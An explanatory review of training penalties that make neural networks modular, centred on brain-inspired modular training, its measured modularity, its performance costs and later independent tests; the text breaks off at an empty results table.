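# Training penalties that make neural networks modular: what they do for interpretability and what they cost as models grow

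## Modules, circuits and training penalties: the background

A modularity penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training objective that favours networks made of modules: groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The idea comes from interpretability research, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs. A network with thousands or billions of connections is too much to understand at once, but dividing it into modules might let someone study one part at a time. The penalty may reduce accuracy because training must balance it against the network's main task. Training can also produce modules that are weakly connected to each other but don't perform separate functions.

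Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of interpretability method. Post-hoc methods analyse a trained network with outside tools, many of which only approximate what the network computes. Intrinsic methods change the architecture or training to make the network itself easier to interpret. Modularity penalties are intrinsic methods, which have historically made networks more transparent but reduced their performance.

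### Weights, layers and loss

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 weights between them. Most work on modularity treats the network as a graph, with neurons as dots and weights as the lines between them.

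Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Language models predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and their usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The designers choose the loss, but training gives them only a list of weights, with no explanation of what those weights compute.

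### Circuits and ablation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and that good results on a finite test set do not show which internal process produced them. To identify that process, researchers look for circuits. A circuit consists of some of a network's components and the connections that carry information between them, and it is sufficient to carry out one specified behaviour.

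A well-known example comes from small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. When a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again, the model predicts C. Two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, are enough to do this. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the later B, the second head finds the position with matching information and raises the probability of the token there, C.

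Researchers check such an explanation by ablation: they switch off part of the network, by setting its activations to zero or to their mean over many inputs, and see whether the behaviour survives. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else. Small circuits rarely pass both tests, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance. One reason is redundancy, since a second pathway may do part of the same job.

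Finding circuits also takes a lot of computation. One standard method, Automatic Circuit Discovery, starts at the output and works backwards through the connections. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time and discards the connection if the output barely changes. Each test needs its own run of the network, so the computation grows with the number of connections.

### Superposition

Circuits would be easier to find if each neuron represented only one thing, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (recognisable properties of the input) than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

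Features can share neurons because a feature can be a direction in the space of activations rather than a single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features as arrows in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Projecting the layer's activations onto a feature's arrow gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. When only the first feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −½, which a function that sets negative values to zero removes. Two neurons can therefore handle three features without error as long as the features appear one at a time. When two appear together, each reads at half its proper strength. The scheme is useful when most features are rare, but it makes individual neurons hard to interpret because neither one corresponds to a single feature.

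Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work showing that neurons can come to represent several unrelated features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The overlap extends to the weights. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Ablating a neuron to test one behaviour therefore disturbs others, and a circuit drawn for one behaviour runs through components that mostly serve other purposes.

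There is decent evidence that training can make networks less tangled. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which most weights are exactly zero, because training keeps only the largest weights in each matrix. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a comparable loss. Ablating the few components in a circuit badly damaged the behaviour, so the small circuits weren't an artefact of the pruning. But Barez and colleagues note that greater sparsity generally lowers performance, that this training takes substantially more computing power than usual, and that it remains hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

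### The argument for modules

A network can have very few connections and still not divide into separate modules, because sparsity only limits the number of connections, while modularity depends on which neurons they link.

Suppose two neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each, with a million weights between them. Splitting both layers into four modules, with 250 neurons from each layer in every module and connections only within a module, leaves 62,500 weights per module and 250,000 in total. A researcher who knows which module handles a behaviour then has to search only a sixteenth of the original weights. If each feature were also represented in only one module, a neuron could combine only the features of its own module.

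Interpreting modules in isolation is feasible only if they interact minimally, as Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) note in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. Even when the weights meet this condition, the argument can fail in two other ways. A module can be as tangled inside as the whole network was, or the boundary between two modules can split a single computation, leaving the researcher unable to explain either half.

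### Why ordinary training does not ask for modules

Training objectives often include a penalty on the weights. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of their absolute values, and L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares. Both favour small weights, but neither encourages the network to form modules.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that ordinary training doesn't tend to make networks modular because of a symmetry. If two neurons in the same layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, so the task loss doesn't change. The L1 and L2 penalties don't change either, because the weights have the same values in a different order. Training therefore has no reason to favor one position in a layer over another. Position does matter in brains, which are strikingly modular, because longer connections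 take up more volume, use more energy and add delay.

L1 and L2 penalize a weight equally wherever it is in the network. A weight of 0.5 between two would-be modules adds as much to the penalty as a weight of 0.5 inside one, so neither penalty steers gradient descent toward the second. Symmetry under renumbering the neurons can't be the whole explanation, because a module's members stay connected to each other whatever their order.

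Modules may still form if the task favours them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies that found imperfect modularity in ordinary networks. This modularity is weak. Golechha and colleagues took a network trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used a clustering algorithm to find the best split into two groups. About 60 per cent of the squared weight lay inside the groups, compared with 50 per cent for a random split.

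### The penalised loss

The remedy is to put a price on the wrong connections. In its general form,

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty is a number computed from the network, lower for the kind of network the researcher wants, and λ (lambda) sets how much that preference counts. Gradient descent then minimises the sum.

An example with a single weight *w* shows what λ does. Suppose the task loss is ½(*w* − 1)², which is lowest at *w* = 1, and the penalty is L1, which for one weight is |*w*|. The best weight is then 1 − λ when λ is below 1, and zero when λ is 1 or more.

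- At λ = 0 training is ordinary: *w* is 1 and the task loss is 0.
- At λ = 0.25 the weight falls to 0.75 and the task loss rises to 0.03.
- At λ = 0.5 the weight is 0.5 and the task loss is 0.125.
- From λ = 1 upwards the weight is gone, and the task loss stays at 0.5.

With an L2 penalty, the best weight is 1/(1 + 2λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. People who want to remove connections entirely therefore tend to use L1.

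In a whole network, gradient descent with a small λ can often remove connections that the task hardly needs, and mild regularisation sometimes improves performance on new data. As λ rises, the task needs more of the connections that remain, so removing them reduces performance more. With L1 and a large enough λ, the optimal network has no connections at all. The question is whether some intermediate λ makes the network modular while keeping it good at its task.

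The value of λ means little by itself, because different penalties have different units. Liu and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 1 on different tasks. Golechha and colleagues used 40 with a different penalty, but the larger number does not show that they penalized their networks more strongly.

### Measuring modularity: Newman's Q

To tell whether a penalty worked, one needs a score for how modular a graph is. The obvious candidate is the number of connections that cross between groups, and it fails at once: put every node into one group and nothing crosses. In 2006 Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, argued that a good division has fewer crossing edges than chance would lead one to expect. His score Q compares the edges inside groups with the number to expect if the same edges ran at random:

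Q = (1/2m) × Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m), summed over all pairs *i*, *j* in the same group.

Here m is the number of edges, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes *i* and *j* share an edge and 0 if not, and kᵢ is the number of edges at node *i*. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected number of edges between the two nodes, which is larger for nodes that have many edges.

In an example network with six nodes and seven edges, a, b and c form one triangle, d, e and f form another, and one edge joins c to d. The table gives Q for four ways of dividing the nodes into groups, where Q is the difference between the second and third columns, divided by seven.

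| Division | Edges inside groups | Expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and d, e, f | 6 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
| a, b, d and c, e, f | 2 | 3.5 | −0.21 |
| a alone, the rest together | 5 | 5.29 | −0.04 |
| all six together | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The split into two triangles scores highest, as it should, and one big group scores 0. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, the earlier paper that defined the measure, gives 1 as the maximum and about 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range for networks with real community structure. With two groups of equal size, the maximum is 0.5, which the six nodes would reach without the edge from c to d.

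Q is hard to use as a training penalty. Calculating it requires first finding the best division of the network, which Newman thought probably intractable to do exactly for large graphs, and gradient descent cannot make the discrete choice of which node belongs in which group. Researchers therefore penalise quantities that are easier to work with. Brain-inspired modular training places the neurons in space and penalises long connections. Other methods penalise the normalised cut, a measure of the connection weight between clusters relative to the clusters' size, or fix the clusters in advance and penalise connections between them. A mixture of experts is a model whose layers contain many small subnetworks, only a few of which process each token. Its designers can restrict which subnetworks work together.

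### Separate weights without separate functions

Q and related measures quantify structural modularity, the separation visible in the weights. Interpretability requires functional specialisation, meaning that a module performs an identifiable task that the other modules don't. Structural modularity does not necessarily lead to functional specialisation.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with a network made of two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each. Each half received its own handwritten digit. If both digits were odd or both even, the network had to output the first digit, and otherwise the second. Each half could therefore specialise completely, recognising its own digit and passing the other half only whether that digit was odd or even. They fixed the share of possible connections between the halves, from a single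 connection in each direction up to all 10,000, and trained the network without a modularity penalty.

They measured specialisation in three ways. First, they retrained a narrow output stage on each half to test how well that half could identify each digit. Second, they searched the trained network for the 5 per cent of weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many were in the half that received that digit. Third, they held one digit fixed while varying the other and measured how much each half's activity changed. For each measure, they compared a half's score on its own digit with its score on the other half's digit.

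All three measures rose as the connections between the halves became scarcer, so structural modularity does encourage specialisation, but only when few of those connections remain. Béna and Goodman found little or no specialisation at Q = 0.35, almost exactly the score of the two triangles above. By their formula, a network with that score has about 18 per cent of the possible connections between its halves. Two of the measures began to climb only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1 per cent were left, and the weight search showed a substantial rise only from about Q = 0.4. A network can therefore look clearly modular as a graph while both of its halves work on both digits.

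This result comes from one toy task and one small recurrent network, so the thresholds may not carry over to anything larger. The task was also close to ideal for specialisation, with two separate inputs and only a single bit to exchange. That makes the result more worrying for penalties that only weaken the connections between modules.

### Three questions for every method

The claim that a penalty "makes networks modular and interpretable" combines several claims, and some can be true while others are false. Golechha and colleagues, for example, found smaller circuits in their modular networks than in ordinary ones, but no more specialisation. It helps to ask the same three questions about each method.

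1. **Did the network become modular?** The answer should be a number, compared with the same number for a network trained without the penalty. Scores from different papers don't share a scale: a Q of 0.5 is perfect for two equal groups, while 50 per cent of the squared weight inside two equal groups is what chance would give.

2. **Did that help anyone interpret the network, and by what test?** A picture in which the modules are visible is the weakest evidence. Ablation is better, because it shows what depends on a module, and so is a measured reduction in effective circuit size, the share of a network's parameters left after pruning away everything that one behaviour doesn't need. Any such test needs an ordinary network beside it, since neurons grouped arbitrarily may look specialised too.

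3. **What performance was lost, and against which baseline?** The fair comparison is an otherwise equal network trained on the same data for the same time without the penalty. A comparison with a network under plain L1 answers something else, namely whether the modular penalty is better than ordinary sparsity. Training overhead, the extra time, memory or hardware inefficiency that a method adds, is a separate expense: a method can match the baseline's accuracy and still be too slow to use on a large model.

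## Penalising long connections: brain-inspired modular training

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) gives every neuron a position and adds a penalty to the loss for each connection, which is larger the farther apart the two neurons are. It also periodically swaps neurons within a layer when that lowers the total penalty. Researchers in evolutionary biology had used a similar penalty about ten years earlier, in tiny networks that they evolved by mutation and selection, and found that it produced modules. Liu and colleagues built the penalty into gradient descent and used it for interpretability.

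### Positions, lengths and costs

The neurons in an ordinary layer have numbers but no locations, so neuron 3 is no closer to neuron 4 than to neuron 90. BIMT places them on a plane. Each layer is a horizontal row of width A with evenly spaced neurons, and neighbouring rows are a distance y* apart. Neuron j of layer i, which contains nᵢ neurons, sits at

horizontal position x = A × j / nᵢ, vertical position = i × y*.

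A connection from a neuron at x in one row to a neuron at x′ in the next has the length

d = |x − x′| + y*.

This is the distance someone would walk on a street grid, first sideways and then up. (The preprint multiplied the sideways part by A a second time, which the journal version corrected.) The connection cost adds up length times absolute weight over the whole network, and each bias b counts as a connection of length y*:

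total loss = prediction loss + λ × (Σ d|w| + Σ y*|b|).

Most of the experiments use A = 2 and y* = 0.5. With these values, a weight of 0.3 between two vertically aligned neurons has length 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.15. The same weight across the full width of the row has length 2.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.75, five times as much.

In the one-weight example from the background, the best weight under plain L1 was 1 − λ. Multiplying the penalty by the connection's length d changes the best weight to 1 − λd, or to zero if λd is 1 or more. At λ = 0.5, a weight between aligned neurons ends up at 0.75, while a weight across the full width goes to zero, even though both are equally useful to the task.

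Without the distance y*, vertical connections, which are the shortest, would carry no penalty even if they were useless. The width A controls how much more sideways connections are penalised, and setting A = 0 reduces the method to plain L1. Doubling A and y* together has the same effect as doubling λ, so the balance between long and short connections depends only on the ratio of A to y*. For the experiments on formulas, Liu and colleagues lowered y* to 0.1, which penalised the longest connection 21 times as heavily as the shortest.

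The loss has no term for groups of neurons. A layer could satisfy it with a long chain of neurons, each linked to its neighbour, that has no obvious division into modules. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Seeing is Believing with MIT’s Ziming Liu*, Liu said he had worried about this difference between locality and modularity before he saw the results.

### What swapping repairs

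Gradient descent can change the strength of connections but not the positions of neurons. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with one of each at the left edge and one at the right. The task requires each input to reach the output on its own side, but training happens to have routed each signal through the hidden neuron on the opposite side. With a layer width of A = 2 and a layer spacing of y* = 0.5, the four connections each have length 2.5, so if their weights have size 1, the connection cost is 10. Swapping the hidden neurons, along with their connections, would reduce it to 2.

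To reach a much better arrangement by gradient descent, the network would have to grow a new route while the old one was still working. A new route starts with weights near zero, and its effect on the output is roughly the product of the two weights along it. Two weights of 0.01 contribute about 0.0001, while the penalty is proportional to their sum, 0.02. For small enough weights, the penalty always outweighs the benefit, so gradient descent pushes them back to zero. The network is stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse even though a much better arrangement exists.

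A swap exchanges two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, in a single step. Because of the symmetry described in the background, this changes the connection lengths but not the prediction loss.

A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, far too many to try. BIMT therefore scores each neuron's importance:

s = Σ|incoming weights| + Σ|outgoing weights|.

Every S training steps, the swapping procedure takes the k neurons with the highest scores in each layer. For each one, it computes the connection cost after swapping it with every other neuron in the layer, and makes the best swap if that lowers the cost. Liu and colleagues used S = 200, with k = 6 for the formulas and k = 30 for most of the other tasks. Input and output neurons could also be swapped, unless the researchers turned this off.

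Liu and colleagues give the computation for a round of swaps as O(nkL), where L is the number of layers. For three layers of 100 neurons with k = 30, there are 9,000 candidate swaps per round, and a run of 20,000 steps has 100 rounds. Each candidate also requires adding up the lengths of all the weights attached to two neurons, so the arithmetic grows faster than the number of candidates. If k is fixed, the number of candidates grows in proportion to the layer's width, but the swaps reach a shrinking share of the neurons. If k grows with the width, the number of candidates grows with the square of the width. They list the overhead as a limitation, and independent tests have since measured it.

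Liu added swaps to the method after he trained a network on modular addition without them and its connections crossed and crossed back like a flattened double helix. He considered making the positions trainable, but his adviser Max Tegmark suggested swapping as the simplest thing to try. Liu told The Cognitive Revolution that swaps only make the network look tidier on some tasks, but on others they also lower the prediction loss, because a network with shorter connections has a smaller penalty and gives up less accuracy to reduce it.

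Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on a small regression problem with the outputs x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 alone gave a sparse network with no modules. Adding either the distance term or the swaps made the network easier to read, and the full method produced two parallel modules. The full method's test loss was higher than without any penalty but lower than with L1 alone. When they then deleted the smallest weights, networks trained with the distance term, with or without swaps, had the lowest loss for a given number of remaining parameters.

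### Formulas with a known structure

Liu and colleagues first experimented with formulas whose structure they had chosen in advance. They trained each network for 20,000 steps to predict a formula's value from inputs between −1 and 1. They set λ ten times higher in the middle half of training than in the first and last quarters. When λ is lowered at the end, the remaining weights can regain some of the size they lost under the penalty.

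One network had to predict x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. The two outputs share no inputs, so the ideal network consists of two unconnected halves. BIMT produced such a network, and the swaps moved x₂ next to x₄ and x₁ next to x₃. A second network had to predict x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². In one of its layers only three neurons remained active, one for each square. A third had to predict the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and a single neuron near its output closely tracked the sum under the square root.

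With so few weights left, it was possible to write the networks down as formulas. The neurons used a smooth activation function, σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and in the first network the square of x came out as

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x).

This works because σ is slightly curved near zero, and the first term cancels most of its slope. The approximation is fairly rough. It gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, when the right answer is 1 for both. More neurons would fit the curve better, but each would add to the connection cost.

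Liu and colleagues also trained a network on Two Moon, a standard exercise in separating two interleaved crescents of points. The trained network had six useful hidden neurons, and removing any of the important weights caused wrong classifications. The researchers could explain how each weight affected the boundary between the crescents, but they found no clear modules. In the interview, Liu said this was because the task has no subtasks, so the whole network may be one module.

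### Addition and permutations

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. The network represented each number as a vector of 32 trainable values, called an embedding, and passed the embeddings of the two numbers being added through two hidden layers. After training with BIMT, its connections formed three separate branches. The embeddings of the 59 numbers lay on a circle in two branches and formed a bow tie in the third.

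The intact network got every answer right, but when Liu and colleagues removed one branch, accuracy fell to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the branch. They interpreted this as a form of voting, in which combining the branches' outputs corrects the errors of individual branches.

The comparison with voting doesn't fit the results well. In a vote among three mostly reliable voters, removing one should leave many of the answers intact. When the interviewer raised this, Liu called voting "more like a metaphor". The last layer adds up the branches' outputs, and the branches depend on each other because they were trained together. He thought each branch performs an imperfect version of the same calculation and fails on different pairs of numbers, though he hadn't worked out the details. If so, the branches have separate weights, but none has its own task that someone could study in isolation.

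The exact arrangement was also fragile. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights substantially changed the later layers, although the branches mostly stayed in the same positions. Across different random starts, the number of branches was usually odd. Liu needed 64-bit numbers to get the same network twice, because rounding errors in 32-bit numbers could change the result of training.

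He also reported that the BIMT network added numbers with a different algorithm from the one earlier researchers had found in ordinarily trained networks. This algorithm needs fewer resources but is less accurate on its own, which would explain why the network has several copies of it. Architecture and training settings also affect which algorithm a network learns, so the penalty may not be the only cause. Still, an explanation of a network trained with BIMT may not apply to the ordinary network that someone wanted to understand.

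In the permutation task, the network had to find the result of applying two reorderings of four objects, one after the other. There are 24 such reorderings, which form the group S₄. BIMT left only nine embedding neurons active. This may be because each reordering can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries, and multiplying the matrices combines the reorderings. One of the nine neurons was positive for even permutations and negative for odd ones, and most of the others were active on recognisable subsets of the group.

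In the preprint's main text, Liu and colleagues describe the number nine as agreeing exactly with this theory, but a result in their appendix undermines the simple version. They searched for a linear map from the nine matrix entries to the nine neurons, and the best one still left an error equal to 56 per cent of the embeddings' squared size. They got the same result from 100 random starts. No such map could be exact, because one neuron separates even from odd permutations. That property is the determinant of the matrix, which multiplies entries together and can't be written as a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network combines several representations. The known mathematics helped them recognise what individual neurons respond to, but it didn't fully explain the embedding.

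### What changes in a transformer

Liu and colleagues applied the penalty to every weight matrix in a transformer, including those in the attention heads. Swapping neurons was harder because the heads work independently. Neurons can be swapped only within a head, although two whole heads in the same layer can also be swapped.

The residual stream is a bigger obstacle. It is a list of numbers that each layer of the transformer reads and adds its results to, so a number in position 5 after the first layer is still in position 5 at the second. To move it to position 20, BIMT has to move it in every layer at once. A swap that shortens connections in one layer may lengthen them in five others, and BIMT can only make the swap if the total falls. All the layers that use the residual stream therefore have to share one order, whereas each hidden layer in a simple fully connected network has its own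 and can be reordered separately.

They also removed layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size and therefore works against a penalty meant to shrink them. This caused no trouble in their two-layer transformer. Large language models generally rely on such a step to train stably, so removing it there would be a much bigger change.

The transformer had a width of 32 and one attention head per layer. It was given one example of a rule y = wx, with w unknown, and had to apply the same w to a new x. This is a small case of in-context learning, where a model picks up a rule from its input rather than from training. After training with BIMT, the active neurons were easy to identify. Several correlated with w, but none determined it alone, and certain pairs encoded it jointly and nonlinearly. In a version of the task where the example's x could be close to zero,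 predictions were poor when it was, because finding w means dividing by x.

### Handwritten digits

The largest test used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues arranged the neurons of each layer in a grid, so the network was three-dimensional and the pixels kept their places in the image. Training removed the connections to the outer pixels, which are always blank. The swaps also put the outputs for 1 and 7 side by side, probably because the two digits look alike.

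Most of the large weights in the middle layer were negative, and most in the last layer were positive. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that the network identifies a digit partly by the patterns it lacks. In the interview, Liu said he couldn't say for sure that the network had meaningful modules.

### Did the networks become modular?

In the preprint, Liu and colleagues addressed this with pictures. After a journal reviewer asked them to define modularity and measure it numerically, they added Newman's Q. The table gives averages over five random starts.

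| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Formula with shared squares | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Distance formula | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Two Moon | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
| Addition mod 59 | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
| Permutations (S₄) | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| In-context regression | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| MNIST | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

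BIMT has the highest score on every task, but on the formulas and modular addition, plain L1 accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the improvement. A graph with few edges tends to split into separate parts, which raises Q even without a distance penalty. The distance term and the swaps matter more on the transformer and MNIST, where L1 did little or nothing. However, these two networks are the least modular of the BIMT networks in the table, and the most like those people need help interpreting.

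Maximising Q may also produce the wrong groups. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that a standard algorithm for maximising Q often splits a neural network in ways that don't follow the flow of information from input to output. The algorithm can cut one working module into several pieces, so a high Q doesn't guarantee that the groups it found are the modules visible in the picture.

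### The performance cost

Liu and colleagues report "no or a modest performance drop" with BIMT. Their results are below, again averaged over five random starts, with the standard deviation after each figure. Losses are in thousandths, and lower is better. The last column compares BIMT with training without a penalty.

| Task | Measure | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
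| Formula with independent parts | loss | 5.2 ± 1.0 | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 7.4 ± 1.0 | × 1.4 |
| Formula with shared squares | loss | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.012 ± 0.003 | 0.080 ± 0.015 | × 7 |
| Distance formula | loss | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | × 11 |
| Two Moon | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |
| Addition mod 59 | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |
| Permutations (S₄) | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |
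| In-context regression | loss | 0.078 ± 0.018 | 0.072 ± 0.010 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | × 2.3 |
| MNIST | accuracy | 98.5 ± 0.2% | 98.4 ± 0.3% | 98.2 ± 0.3% | −0.3 points |

The phrase fits MNIST, where the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The preprint reported a slightly bigger drop in accuracy, from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. The phrase fits the formulas much less well. Two of their losses rose about sevenfold (eightfold in the preprint) and elevenfold, and the loss on in-context regression more than doubled.

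These errors are still small in absolute terms. For the distance formula, the typical error rose from about 0.01 to 0.04, on outputs between 0 and 2.8, which is acceptable for someone who wants to discover the structure of a formula. But the losses were tiny to begin with because the tasks were easy, and an elevenfold increase may matter more on a harder task.

The three rows at 100 per cent are weak evidence that BIMT does not harm performance. Accuracy measures only whether the highest-scoring answer is correct, so a network can assign the correct answer a much lower probability without its accuracy falling. These tasks were too easy for accuracy to show any harm.

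Each row also reports only one setting of λ, so the table can't show how much accuracy a network loses as it becomes more modular. Liu told The Cognitive Revolution that a smaller λ might have kept three or four neurons for computing a square, instead of two, and fitted it better.

It is also unclear what caused the losses. BIMT makes networks sparser as well as more modular, and Liu and colleagues conceded to a reviewer that they couldn't tell which was responsible. The distance term seems to be the cause, since L1 alone did almost no harm on three of the four tasks with a reported loss. But that conclusion holds only if the two penalties are equally strong overall. With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the average connection between two random positions has a length of about 0.77. Setting A to 0 without changing λ would cut this to 0.1, so an L1 penalty with the same λ would be almost eight times weaker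 on average. A proper test would compare networks with the same number of remaining weights.

### What "interpretable" rested on

Most of the evidence was visual. Liu and colleagues drew every connection with a thickness proportional to its weight and looked for structure. Connections too thin to see could still have mattered together, but Liu said that setting the small weights to zero didn't affect the output of the formula networks. Ablation added evidence for the Two Moon and modular addition tasks, and group theory added some for the permutation task.

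BIMT's clearest successes came on tasks where the researchers already knew what structure to look for. They chose formulas with independent parts or shared squares, then found those parts and squares in the network. This is a reasonable first test, because a method that can't recover a known structure is unlikely to reveal an unknown one. On MNIST, where the structure wasn't known in advance, the network became sparser, but it remained doubtful whether it had modules. The researchers also didn't compare their ablation of the addition network with the same ablation on an ordinary network, so it can't show that BIMT made the parts easier to tell apart.

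Inspecting a diagram of the network also stops working as networks grow. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the MNIST network was already harder to read than the others, and worried that larger networks would vary even more from one random start to the next. Liu and colleagues list both problems among their limitations and suggest that a hierarchy of modules inside modules might help. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the method without relying on visual inspection, by applying automated circuit discovery to networks trained with it.

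### Later uses of the method

Liu, Khona and colleagues applied BIMT to recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in as input. Even without BIMT, these networks can have groups of neurons that are active together on the same subtask but are not strongly connected or close to each other. The addition network had the opposite problem, with separate weights but overlapping functions. They tested whether BIMT could make the neurons that work on the same subtask also strongly connected and close together.

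Soligo and colleagues trained agents to move around small grids, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They kept the distances and the swaps but replaced the absolute weight with a logarithm, so that two weights of 0.5 receive a larger penalty than one weight of 1 over the same distance. This pushes training to concentrate a signal in one connection. After training, they pruned the networks and trained them further without the penalty, which improved both the agents' success rate and the networks' modularity.

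Separate modules formed for horizontal and vertical movement, and a third for depth when the grid had three dimensions. Soligo and colleagues checked what the modules did by changing weights and watching how the agent moved. In a task with two keys, both modules kept using the information about which key to fetch, even under a strong penalty, because both needed it. Success rates fell moderately as λ rose. In the tasks with moving obstacles, networks under a strong penalty also gave more weight to the goal and less to the obstacles. An average success rate can hide this kind of problem, because the penalty removes the information that contributes least to the reward, which may be what prevents collisions.

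Liu planned to try language models next. He considered small models trained on simple children's stories, and a short round of BIMT on an already trained model, which would need much less computing power. But he worried that swaps might matter most early in training, before a network's way of solving its task is fixed. No later paper appears to have trained a larger language model with the full method, and the two-layer transformer of width 32 seems to be the closest BIMT has come to one. Other researchers have added different spatial losses to transformers.

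## Independent tests of distance-penalised networks

Most of the early evidence that BIMT makes networks interpretable came from diagrams drawn by its inventors. Three later studies tried using distance-penalised networks to find circuits automatically, place neurons with similar functions together, and identify which part of an agent's network controls which movement. The neuron-placement study isn't independent, because Liu and Tegmark also co-wrote the original BIMT paper.

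### Activation patching on handwritten digits

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained five networks to classify the MNIST digits. One, called dense, had no regularisation, and another had plain L1. The other three combined L1 with the distance term, the swaps, or both (the full method). Nainani used the default settings from Liu and colleagues' code but doesn't give the layer widths. The network Liu and colleagues described had three layers of weights, so these were small networks too.

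Modular training would not necessarily make circuits easier to find, because BIMT arranges neurons by the length of their connections, while a circuit consists of whichever neurons matter for one behaviour, wherever they are. Nainani therefore considered whether modular training would speed up the search for circuits, only make small networks easier to draw, or make good circuits harder to find.

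Nainani used activation patching to look for neurons that detect circles. This method copies activations from one run of a network into another to see which neurons change the output. Nainani paired images of an 8 with images of a 3 because the two shapes differ mainly in whether the strokes close into loops. The final layer of a digit classifier gives each of the ten digits a score, called a logit, and the classifier picks the digit with the highest score.

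1. Run the network on the 8, the "clean" input, and save every neuron's activation and the ten logits.
2. Run it on the 3, the "corrupted" input.
3. Run it on the 3 again, but replace one neuron's activation with the value it had for the 8, and let the later layers calculate as usual.
4. Measure the distance between the new logits and the clean ones, by squaring the ten differences, adding them up and taking the square root.
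5. Do the same for every other neuron, average the distances over many images, and keep the *k* neurons in each layer with the shortest distances.

Suppose the clean run gives the 8 a logit of 6 and the 3 a logit of 1, the corrupted run gives the reverse, and the other eight logits never change. The distance between the two runs' logits is 7.1. If patching one neuron moves the corrupted logits to 4 for the 8 and 3 for the 3, the distance falls to 2.8, so that neuron carries much of the information that separates the digits. If patching another neuron only moves them to 1.5 and 5.5, the distance is still 6.4, and the search will probably discard that neuron.

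Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Nainani avoided this because it tends to miss important neurons in redundant networks. If two neurons do the same job, corrupting one may change nothing, whereas restoring one in a corrupted run shows what it can do alone.

### What sparsity achieved and what locality added

Nainani scored each finished circuit on two measures. The first was the difference between the circuit's logits and those of the whole network. A smaller difference means that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour more closely. The second was circuit sparsity, the share of the network's connections that the circuit leaves out. On circle detection, the full method scored 0.986, which means the circuit kept 1.4 per cent of the connections. The table lists every sparsity score as the percentage of connections kept.

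| Network | Circles: logit difference | Circles: connections left | Lines: logit difference | Lines: connections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
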